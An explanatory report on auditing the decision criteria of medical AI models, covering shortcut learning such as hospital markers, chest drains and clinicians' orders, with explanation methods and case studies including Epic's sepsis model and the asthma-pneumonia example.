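# Explainable AI in healthcare: checking what diagnostic and treatment models base their decisions on before they are used

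## Clinical prediction models, their decision criteria and what an explanation is

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research into methods that show how an AI model arrives at its outputs. In healthcare, developers and hospitals can use these methods to check a model before it is used on patients. They want to know which facts affect its output and whether a doctor would accept those facts as reasons. High test scores are not enough to establish this, because a model can score well by relying on something unrelated to the patient's illness.

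Most of the models this report covers are clinical prediction models, which use a patient's characteristics, such as age, symptoms and blood pressure, to estimate the probability that a disease is present (diagnosis) or that some outcome will follow (prognosis). A triage model estimates how urgently a patient needs care, or whether the patient will need a hospital bed. A treatment model ranks the available options, or estimates how the patient would fare under each. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that there are more than 600 prognostic models for COVID-19 alone, and that very few prediction models of any kind enter routine use.

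### Why training rewards any pattern that works

Developers build a clinical prediction model from past cases. Each case pairs inputs (laboratory values, an X-ray, a page of notes) with a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. The label might be "pneumonia" for a diagnostic model or "admitted to hospital" for a triage model. For a treatment model, it might be the drug the doctor chose or whether the patient survived.

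A neural network starts training with arbitrary internal numbers. It computes a probability for each past patient, and a training algorithm compares that probability with the patient's label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The algorithm repeats this many thousands of times. It uses only the error, which is the same whether the network got the right answer from a shadow on the lung or from a letter stamped in the corner of the X-ray.

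*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes were moved. The training pictures could be sorted by at least three rules, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data indicated that shape was the intended one.

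A decision criterion is a feature of the patient or of the data that, when changed, changes the model's output. A criterion is wrong if it is not a medically valid reason for the decision, or if it stops being predictive when the setting or the treatment changes. A shortcut is a wrong criterion that predicts the label in the training data only because of how the data were collected. A confounder influences both an input and the outcome, which creates a misleading association between them. For example, age makes both grey hair and heart disease more likely, so grey hair predicts heart disease without causing it.

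### A worked example, and the usual measures of performance

In an invented example, hospital A has X-rayed 1,000 patients, 200 of them with pneumonia. Staff wheel a portable scanner to patients who are too ill to walk, and this scanner prints a small P in the corner of the film. The P appears on the films of 180 of the 200 patients with pneumonia and 80 of the 800 without it. A model that uses only the P will learn to output a 69% probability of pneumonia when the P is present (180 of 260) and 3% when it is absent (20 of 740). Hospital B has the same mix of patients, but its staff use whichever scanner is free, so the P appears on the films of half the patients with pneumonia and half of those without it.

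| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia patients with a P on the film | 180 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Other patients with a P on the film | 80 of 800 | 400 of 800 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| True pneumonia rate where the model outputs 69% | 69% | 20% |
| True pneumonia rate where the model outputs 3% | 3% | 20% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Both depend on a decision threshold, the probability above which doctors act. Here any threshold between 3% and 69% gives the same result.

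The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is calculated without a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At hospital A, the P appears only on the sick patient's film in 81 of every 100 such pairs. Another 18 pairs are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

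Calibration is the agreement between estimated and observed risk. The model is perfectly calibrated at hospital A but poorly calibrated at hospital B, where 20% of the patients it gives a 3% risk have pneumonia.

A model can rank patients well by risk even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.91 in 894 women. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10% for choosing the more extensive operation, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no woman would reach the threshold.

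Testing the invented model on a random fifth of hospital A's films, set aside from training, would not have exposed its reliance on the P, because the P predicts pneumonia just as well in those films. Testing it on hospital B's films would be external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from hospitals or periods that did not supply its training data. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of 45 studies of AI models for predicting sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery, found that only 15 had tested their main model on later patients, at another centre or through independent investigators. Some models performed about as well in these tests as they had before, but one model's AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.782 and another's from 0.78 to 0.60.

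A fall of that kind shows that something is wrong, but not what. A steady score doesn't prove that the model is sound either, because the pneumonia model would have scored 0.90 again at a third hospital with hospital A's scanner routine. Collins and colleagues object to the word "validated" because performance varies with place and time, so no single study can establish that a model is valid everywhere. To learn that the model relies on the P, someone has to examine what drives its output.

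### Glass-box models and post hoc explanations

Early medical AI programs could print their reasons. MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised on bacterial infections, used rules supplied by experts. As Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a physician could type WHY during a consultation to see the rule then in use, in English. A neural network has no such rules to print. Its behaviour depends on fitted numbers, often millions of them, none of which has a medical label.

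Some learned models do stay simple enough to read. A glass-box model is one whose complete calculation a person can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a sum of one curve per input:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + …

The left side is the log-odds of the predicted probability p, the scale on which many models add the effects of their inputs. The baseline is b, and each f is a curve that a doctor can look at.

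For other models, researchers rely on post hoc explanations, in which a separate method describes the model's behaviour after training. SHAP, a widely used method, assigns each input a share of a single prediction. This share, called the Shapley value, is the input's average effect on the prediction across the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. LIME fits a small, readable model to the original model's outputs on slightly altered versions of one case.

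Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. She adds that an explanation can reproduce the outputs almost perfectly while using different features. For example, "It predicts pneumonia in patients who are too ill to walk" fits every output of the pneumonia model at hospital A, but the model's calculation depends on a printed letter.

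Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, measured the size of such errors. They trained a glass-box model to detect past heart attacks from the survey answers of 442,067 US respondents, then ran post hoc methods on it as if its workings were hidden. Because they knew the true importance of every input, they could score each method's ranking against it. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, a version of SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed near 0.63 regardless of how much computation it used. They say LIME got roughly half of the ten strongest inputs wrong, though their reported overlap score implies closer to four in ten. The glass-box model was almost as accurate as its competitors, with an AUROC within 0.005 of each.

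That is good evidence for tables of named inputs. It applies less easily to images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself, and Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define there. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, also argue that the label "interpretable" is a claim that needs checking. Their example is the attention weights inside language models, which researchers accepted as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on them.

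Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 15% when the average is 10%, because age adds 2 points, blood pressure adds 4, and current medication subtracts 1. A global explanation concerns the whole model, for example which inputs matter most across all patients, or how the predicted risk changes as one input rises. An auditor needs both, since a wrong criterion that affects only a few patients may not show up in an average. A ranking alone can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether a high value raises or lowers the risk.

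Both kinds describe associations that the model has learned. If a higher blood pressure in the record raises the predicted risk, blood pressure is a decision criterion. This does not show whether lowering the patient's blood pressure would help, and Padmanabhan and colleagues warn against inferring that from an explanation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, because someone with power over others then acts on reasons the model never used. Their example is a judge reading a prediction of reoffending, and a doctor reading a risk score is in much the same position.

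Expert ratings of explanations measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need an explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would improve users' decisions even though they have nothing to do with the model's calculation.

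An odd-looking explanation can be valuable to an auditor. A heatmap is an overlay marking the parts of an image that an explanation method identifies as responsible for the model's output. A heatmap that lit up only the corner of hospital A's films would look broken to a radiologist, but it would be faithful to what the model used.

An auditor can better test an explanation's faithfulness by erasing the parts of the input it ranks highest and checking whether the output changes, then erasing the lowest-ranked parts and checking whether the output stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will pass such tests for every model and input. They would consider it enough to know how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

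### The audit in four steps

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) count a correct output as an error if the model clearly reached it through a flawed process, because they consider such a process likely to produce future errors. An audit of decision criteria looks for these cases before deployment.

1. Write down the medically acceptable criteria. Clinicians should do this for the particular decision, and before anyone sees an explanation, because it is easy to think up a justification afterwards. The same fact can be acceptable for one decision and wrong for another. An earlier angina diagnosis is a fair ground for judging how a known heart patient will do, but in a questionnaire meant to find unrecognised heart disease it gives the answer away. Bin Tareaf and colleagues sorted their 39 inputs by this kind of risk before they trained anything, and removing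 the two worst cost each of their ten models about 0.05 of AUROC.

2. Extract the criteria that the model uses. With a glass-box model this means reading the curves or rules. With any other model it means running post hoc methods, whose results are a list of suspects. The list may include inputs that the model ignores and omit some that it relies on.

3. Test each suspect by changing it and leaving everything else alone. If painting out the P takes the output from 69% to 3%, and painting out an empty patch of the same size does nothing, the P is a decision criterion. Real cases are often messier. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, point out that an artefact can lie on top of tissue that matters, so that hiding it removes real evidence as well. It can also be entangled with a valid feature, as the colours of a skin lesion are with skin tone.

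4. Accept, repair, restrict or reject the model. Developers can repair it by retraining or editing. A hospital that bought the model usually cannot, as Liu and colleagues note, but it can limit where and for whom staff use it. Hospital A might keep the pneumonia model away from portable films, though a model that has learned nothing about lungs is really a case for rejection.

A repaired model has to be tested again. In their cycle for medical images and heart tracings, Pahde and colleagues reveal a suspect feature, model how the network represents it, revise the network, and finally re-evaluate it. The survey study shows why retesting matters. At a single threshold, the glass-box model's detection rate for past heart attacks was about 13 percentage points lower in women than in men. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of about 4 points, because other answers carried some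 of the same information. The gap shrank to about 1 point only when the researchers also adjusted the model's baseline for each sex.

Some researchers hold that clinical trials, not explanations, should determine whether a model is fit for use. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins. Because trials are slow and expensive, discarding these models early can save a good deal of time and money.

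## How medical models come to rely on the wrong criteria

Auditors need some idea of how a model comes to rely on the wrong criteria before they can list the ones to check for. Researchers have documented five main ways this happens. The hospital or its equipment may predict the label, traces of treatment may stand in for the disease, the label may measure the wrong thing, the inputs may include clinicians' own actions, or the model may be able to read demographic traits from an image.

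A model can predict better than chance without having found a medical link. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, trained simple image networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from a US osteoarthritis study (Medical Economics, 2024). Knee X-rays don't show what people eat or drink, yet the networks reached an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans (Medical Independent, 2025). According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the researchers attribute these results to cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. They tried to remove these cues, with little success, because the networks picked up others. A network could also learn to predict the year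 an X-ray was taken.

### The hospital or the scanner predicts the label

Where a patient is X-rayed can affect how the image looks, and it is also correlated with how likely the patient is to be ill. Anything on the image that identifies a hospital with many sick patients therefore predicts illness. The invented example with the printed P worked this way, and *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, reports the same pattern in real data.

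One study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Labels taken from radiologists' reports showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays. A neural network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from both sources combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone.

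The combined score was higher than the score for either hospital alone because AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three-quarters of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so telling the hospitals apart was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUROC of 0.861. In Indiana, where distinguishing between those two hospitals couldn't help, the network's AUROC was 0.815.

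A second network, trained only to tell the hospitals apart, correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the films from NIH and Mount Sinai. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Hiding the token would not have helped much, because on an average NIH film, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

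In the study's most convincing experiment, Zech and colleagues set the pneumonia rates themselves. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a network on each group. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
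| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the gap between the hospitals widened, the network did better on their own patients and worse on those in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 films there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain any other way.

A model built for a single hospital can still rely on the wrong criteria. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their films apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the ward films (41.1%) than on the emergency department films (32.8%).

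The danger for patients is that their risk estimate depends partly on where they had the X-ray. The same faint signs of pneumonia could get a lower score at a hospital with few cases than at Mount Sinai. Doctors who had seen only the internal test results would also trust the score more than they should.

### Treatment leaves traces that stand in for disease

A pneumothorax is a leak of air into the space between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. If many of the training X-rays were taken after treatment, a network can score well by detecting the drain rather than the pneumothorax.

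Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) describe such a case in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

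The network did best on patients with drains, whose doctors already knew they had a pneumothorax. Patients without drains need the diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. A hospital that looked only at the overall score of 0.87 would not have known that the network did worse on these patients.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove that the network used the drains, because doctors may put drains into larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see anyway. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. In two collections of X-rays, and in both men and women, networks gave higher pneumothorax probabilities to films with drains, even when those films were labelled as having no pneumothorax.

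Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the problem without a radiologist. They used a standard clustering algorithm to group the pneumothorax films by the network's internal representation of them, then compared groups with high and low error rates. Drains appeared on 17% of films in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. The same method did not separate the subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays, so it is a useful aid but can't replace a person examining the errors.

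Treatment can also distort the outcome that a model learns to predict. One pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively.

### The label measures the wrong thing

Sometimes the inputs are reasonable but the label is flawed. Developers often want to predict something that nobody has recorded, such as how much care a patient needs, so they use a recorded quantity in its place. If something other than need also affects that quantity, the model learns that influence too.

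In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm of a kind US health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It scored patients by their predicted healthcare costs. Sicker people tend to cost more, but costs also depend on access to care, and the US system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Without this gap, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those receiving extra help instead of 17.7%.

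An auditor who only looked at which inputs drove the score could easily miss this, because past hospital visits and prescriptions are sensible evidence of how ill someone is and also predict costs well. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with direct measures of illness. The remedy was to change the label rather than delete an input. Moving away from predicting cost alone cut the bias by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. Triage models can have the same weakness when their label is a doctor's past decision to admit a patient.

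### Clinicians' own actions are inputs

A hospital record describes what the staff did as well as the patient's condition. If a doctor suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the first sign in the record may be an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. A model that uses such orders as inputs can predict sepsis by detecting that a doctor already suspects it.

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model calculated a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and its inputs included antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that its developers had also defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

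*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. A 2026 meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three evaluations and found an AUC of 0.65.

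Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They took 77,582 hospital stays and scored the same model with three different cut-off times:

- With every prediction up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87.
- With only the predictions from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62.
- With only the predictions from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis), it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

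Some of that fall is expected, because the record contains less information of any kind early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this by building a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. By that comparison, the difficulty of predicting sepsis early could account for more than half of the Epic model's drop from 0.62 to 0.47. The rest is consistent with the model relying on what doctors had already done.

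The model often misses sepsis that staff have not already noticed. Before treatment began, it flagged only one in five patients who went on to develop sepsis, and about 95% of the patients it flagged never developed it. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them.

However, MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see Epic's sepsis alerts. An alert that partly reflects a doctor's suspicion might still speed up treatment, for example by making a nurse or pharmacist aware of that suspicion. But this benefit would depend on a doctor having already suspected sepsis.

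### Demographic traits are readable from the image

Neural networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. For *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays labelled with patients' self-reported race. The best networks identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, and networks tested on another hospital's X-rays reached at least 0.96. Networks could also identify race from chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand or neck.

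The team then looked for the cue the networks were using to predict race but did not find it. Body mass index predicted race hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.55), and recorded diagnoses did little better (0.61 at most). Blacking out any one-ninth of the image left the networks' AUROC at 0.90 or above. Networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

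A model can use race as a shortcut when race is correlated with the diagnoses in its training data. If a hospital diagnoses one group later, or records its illnesses less completely, a model that can detect race from an image can use it to predict who has a diagnosis on file. The model would then be more likely to miss disease again in that group, and a radiologist looking at the same image could not tell why.

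Whether diagnostic networks use race to predict disease is less certain. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to find disease, froze everything except its last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. The retrained network identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.86. This proves that the original network contained information about race, but not that its disease predictions depended on it. Banerjee and colleagues think it likely that they did. Proving it would require changing the racial signal in an image, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the diagnosis changed, which is difficult when nobody knows what the signal is.

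### Why testing on held-out patients misses these criteria

Testing a model on randomly held-out patients from the training hospital reveals whether it has memorised its training patients, which is called overfitting. This test would not have exposed reliance on the printed P, and it misses reliance on chest drains and antibiotic orders, because all three predict the label just as well in the held-out patients.

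Testing does not reveal a bad label, because the test compares the model's answers with that same label. If the label is cost, a model that predicts cost perfectly would get a perfect score, even if cost is the wrong thing to predict.

External validation helps when the cue differs between hospitals, as the metal tokens did, but much less when the cue is the same everywhere. Doctors everywhere put drains into patients with collapsed lungs and order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so a model that relies on these cues may also score well on a second hospital's data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, an audit of COVID-19 X-ray models, also warns of this.

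Researchers found the problems in these cases by testing for a specific flaw they suspected. They separated patients with and without drains, cut off the data at the first antibiotic order, or compared a cost score with actual illness. Such tests are possible only if someone suspects the flaw and the data allow it to be checked. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the usual method of splitting test patients by recorded attributes, such as sex or age, cannot find failures caused by image features that nobody recorded.

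### Irrelevant, unstable and unfair criteria

The metal token on an X-ray is medically irrelevant. Removing it would take nothing away from a sound diagnosis.

Even strong evidence of a disease can be a wrong criterion. A chest drain is excellent evidence of a pneumothorax, or at least that a doctor has diagnosed one, but it does not help a model find the undiagnosed cases it is meant to catch. Similarly, an antibiotic order is evidence of sepsis. It would be a sensible input for forecasting how many intensive-care beds a hospital will need tomorrow, but a poor one for an alarm meant to go off before a doctor is worried.

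Demographic traits are harder to judge. An enlarged heart is more common in older people, and *RoentMod* (2026) notes that networks can estimate age accurately from a chest film. A network might therefore give an older patient a higher probability of an enlarged heart without measuring the heart any better. This could improve average accuracy, but a young patient with an enlarged heart would be more likely to go undiagnosed. A doctor who wants an overall probability might accept age as a criterion, but one who wants an independent reading of the film would not. Race poses a further problem because its link to the label may come from unequal care, which a model relying on race would then help to continue.

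What developers can do about a wrong criterion depends on whether it is informative. They can remove an irrelevant criterion and lose only apparent accuracy, but removing an informative one usually lowers the model's score at the original hospital and may discard useful information. Restricting when or for which patients staff use the model is sometimes better.

### Whether current models still have the problem

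The classic cases involve models from before 2022, but newer studies still find models relying on the wrong parts of medical images. *Mask of Truth* (2025) tested image networks with different parts of the images masked. The networks' scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays but no sign of any for glaucoma, an eye disease, though shortcuts can be harder to detect there, according to the study. Developers now often build many medical tools on one large pre-trained model, and *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) raises the concern that a shortcut in that model can spread to all of them.

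*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose and medical vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, and found that good average accuracy hid very poor results on particular diagnoses. Their average scores are therefore no more reassuring than those of older networks, although this doesn't show that the models were using shortcuts.

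Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The original model did worse at every site. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.80 to 0.90 before the first sign that a clinician suspected it. This small drop suggests that the new version depends much less than the original did on doctors having already acted, although medication is still among its inputs, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

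The new model still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. The test also could not identify missed cases among patients whose sepsis was never treated, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had eventually ordered both cultures and antibiotics. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

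## Auditing models of patient records: risk curves, Shapley values and queries

Models that use patient records are easier to audit than image models in one respect, because every input already has a name, such as age, potassium level or asthma. The auditor still has to find out how the model uses each one. If the model is additive, its risk curves show this directly. For most other models, auditors compute Shapley values. When a supplier gives access only to a model's predictions, an auditor can still learn a good deal by entering data for invented patients and recording how the predictions change.

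### Reading the curves of an additive model

The sum of curves that makes up an additive glass-box model can also include terms for selected pairs of inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the curve for input i, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for inputs i and j together, which software usually draws as a coloured map.

A common model of this type is the explainable boosting machine. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) describe how it learns in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*. The training algorithm cycles through the inputs many times, using small decision trees to adjust one input's curve at a time and reduce the remaining error. It adds pair terms where two inputs have a joint effect that their separate curves miss. It also repeats the training on different subsamples of patients and averages the resulting curves.

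Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a closely related model to predict which patients admitted with pneumonia would die. About 11% of the patients died. The model's baseline is −2.2 in log-odds, a risk of 10%, and each curve raises or lowers a patient's log-odds from there. The age curve is at −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If the other terms add up to zero, the predicted risk is 7.8% for a patient under 50 and 13.6% for one aged 86.

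A clinician reading such a curve can check whether it goes in the expected direction, whether it jumps where nothing in the body changes suddenly, and whether each part is based on enough patients. Error bars help with the last check. Caruana and colleagues based theirs on the variation between 100 subsamples, and attributed an apparent fall in risk after the age of 100 to the small number of patients that old.

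| Input | What the curve shows | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Small jumps in risk at 67 and 86 | Possibly retirement and changes of insurance at 67; at 86, different treatment of the very old, or chance |
| Blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test | Lower risk when the record has no value | Doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well |
| Heart rate | High risk at 10–30 and 125–200 beats a minute, with no recorded patients between 40 and 120 | The database stored normal heart rates as zero |
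| Body temperature | At least one point more risk above 41.5°C | Severe infection |
| Age and cancer together | Highest risk for the youngest patients with cancer | Possibly cancers that began in childhood and were never cured |

The curve for blood urea nitrogen shows the same kind of wrong criterion as the sepsis models. The predicted risk is lower when the test is missing, because doctors did not order it for patients they thought looked well. At a hospital that tests everyone on arrival, no patient would get this reduction, so the estimates would change even if the patients were just as ill.

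### Why asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients

The pneumonia data came from a 1990s project that aimed to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals. They chose 46 pieces of information about each patient, including whether the patient had asthma. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models had similar error rates. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

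One of the eight methods learned rules that a person could read, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". Caruana and colleagues report that, on one of the project's datasets, the method learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, the opposite of what any doctor would expect.

The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In the slides for a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Neither source gives figures for how much each factor contributed.

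A model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk could have led doctors to send them home, without the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive. The underlying problem was that every patient in the data had been in hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, who developed the rule-based model, had warned of this in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). Their model could learn only who was likely to survive in hospital, so using it to choose patients for home treatment meant assuming that those patients would do as well at home.

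The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive model in which every curve is a straight line. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew of ways to remove it, such as leaving asthmatic patients out of the training data or deleting the asthma input. But they decided against using the networks on patients because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get more intensive care, and a network might then rate pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because, although it had also learned that asthma lowered risk, they could see the weight and change it.

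The additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the same patients two decades later showed that this caution was reasonable. Its asthma curve had the same fault, and the model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more intensive care. A 2017 conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list and notes that the rule-based method had found none of these other patterns. It also suggests that the old neural network had learned them, but reports no test of this. Being readable did not make the additive model less accurate. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

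Whether the asthma curve is a fault depends on what the model is used for. In the 2022 slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the unedited model good for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the care they usually get. But a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

### What editing a curve does, and what it leaves behind

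Someone who finds a bad curve in an additive model can flatten it to zero or redraw it. Suppose a patient's terms add up to −2.2, of which asthma contributes −0.5 (an invented figure). Flattening the asthma curve raises the total to −1.7 and the predicted risk from 10% to 15%. For patients without asthma, the total changes only by the small constant that keeps the curve's average at zero. Caruana and colleagues centre the curves this way so that deleting one does not shift the average prediction.

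Flattening the curve stops the model from lowering its risk estimate for asthma, but it doesn't show the true risk of untreated pneumonia in someone with asthma, because the data contain no such patients. Redrawing the curve so that asthma raises the risk requires a doctor to judge by how much. The usual test on held-out patients can't confirm the repair, because asthmatic patients in the test data also got intensive care and survived. The edited model will probably score slightly worse on them than the dangerous original.

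Correlated inputs also make the curves harder to correct. The pneumonia data also recorded wheezing and chronic lung disease, which often accompany asthma, and the algorithm can spread a single effect over several such inputs. If the benefit of intensive care amounts to −0.6, the model might store −0.3 in the asthma curve and −0.3 in the wheezing curve. An editor who flattens only the asthma curve then removes only half of the effect for a wheezing asthmatic. Deleting the asthma input and retraining may be worse, because the wheezing curve can absorb the missing half. Caruana and colleagues warn that curves change in this way when developers add or remove correlated inputs and retrain.

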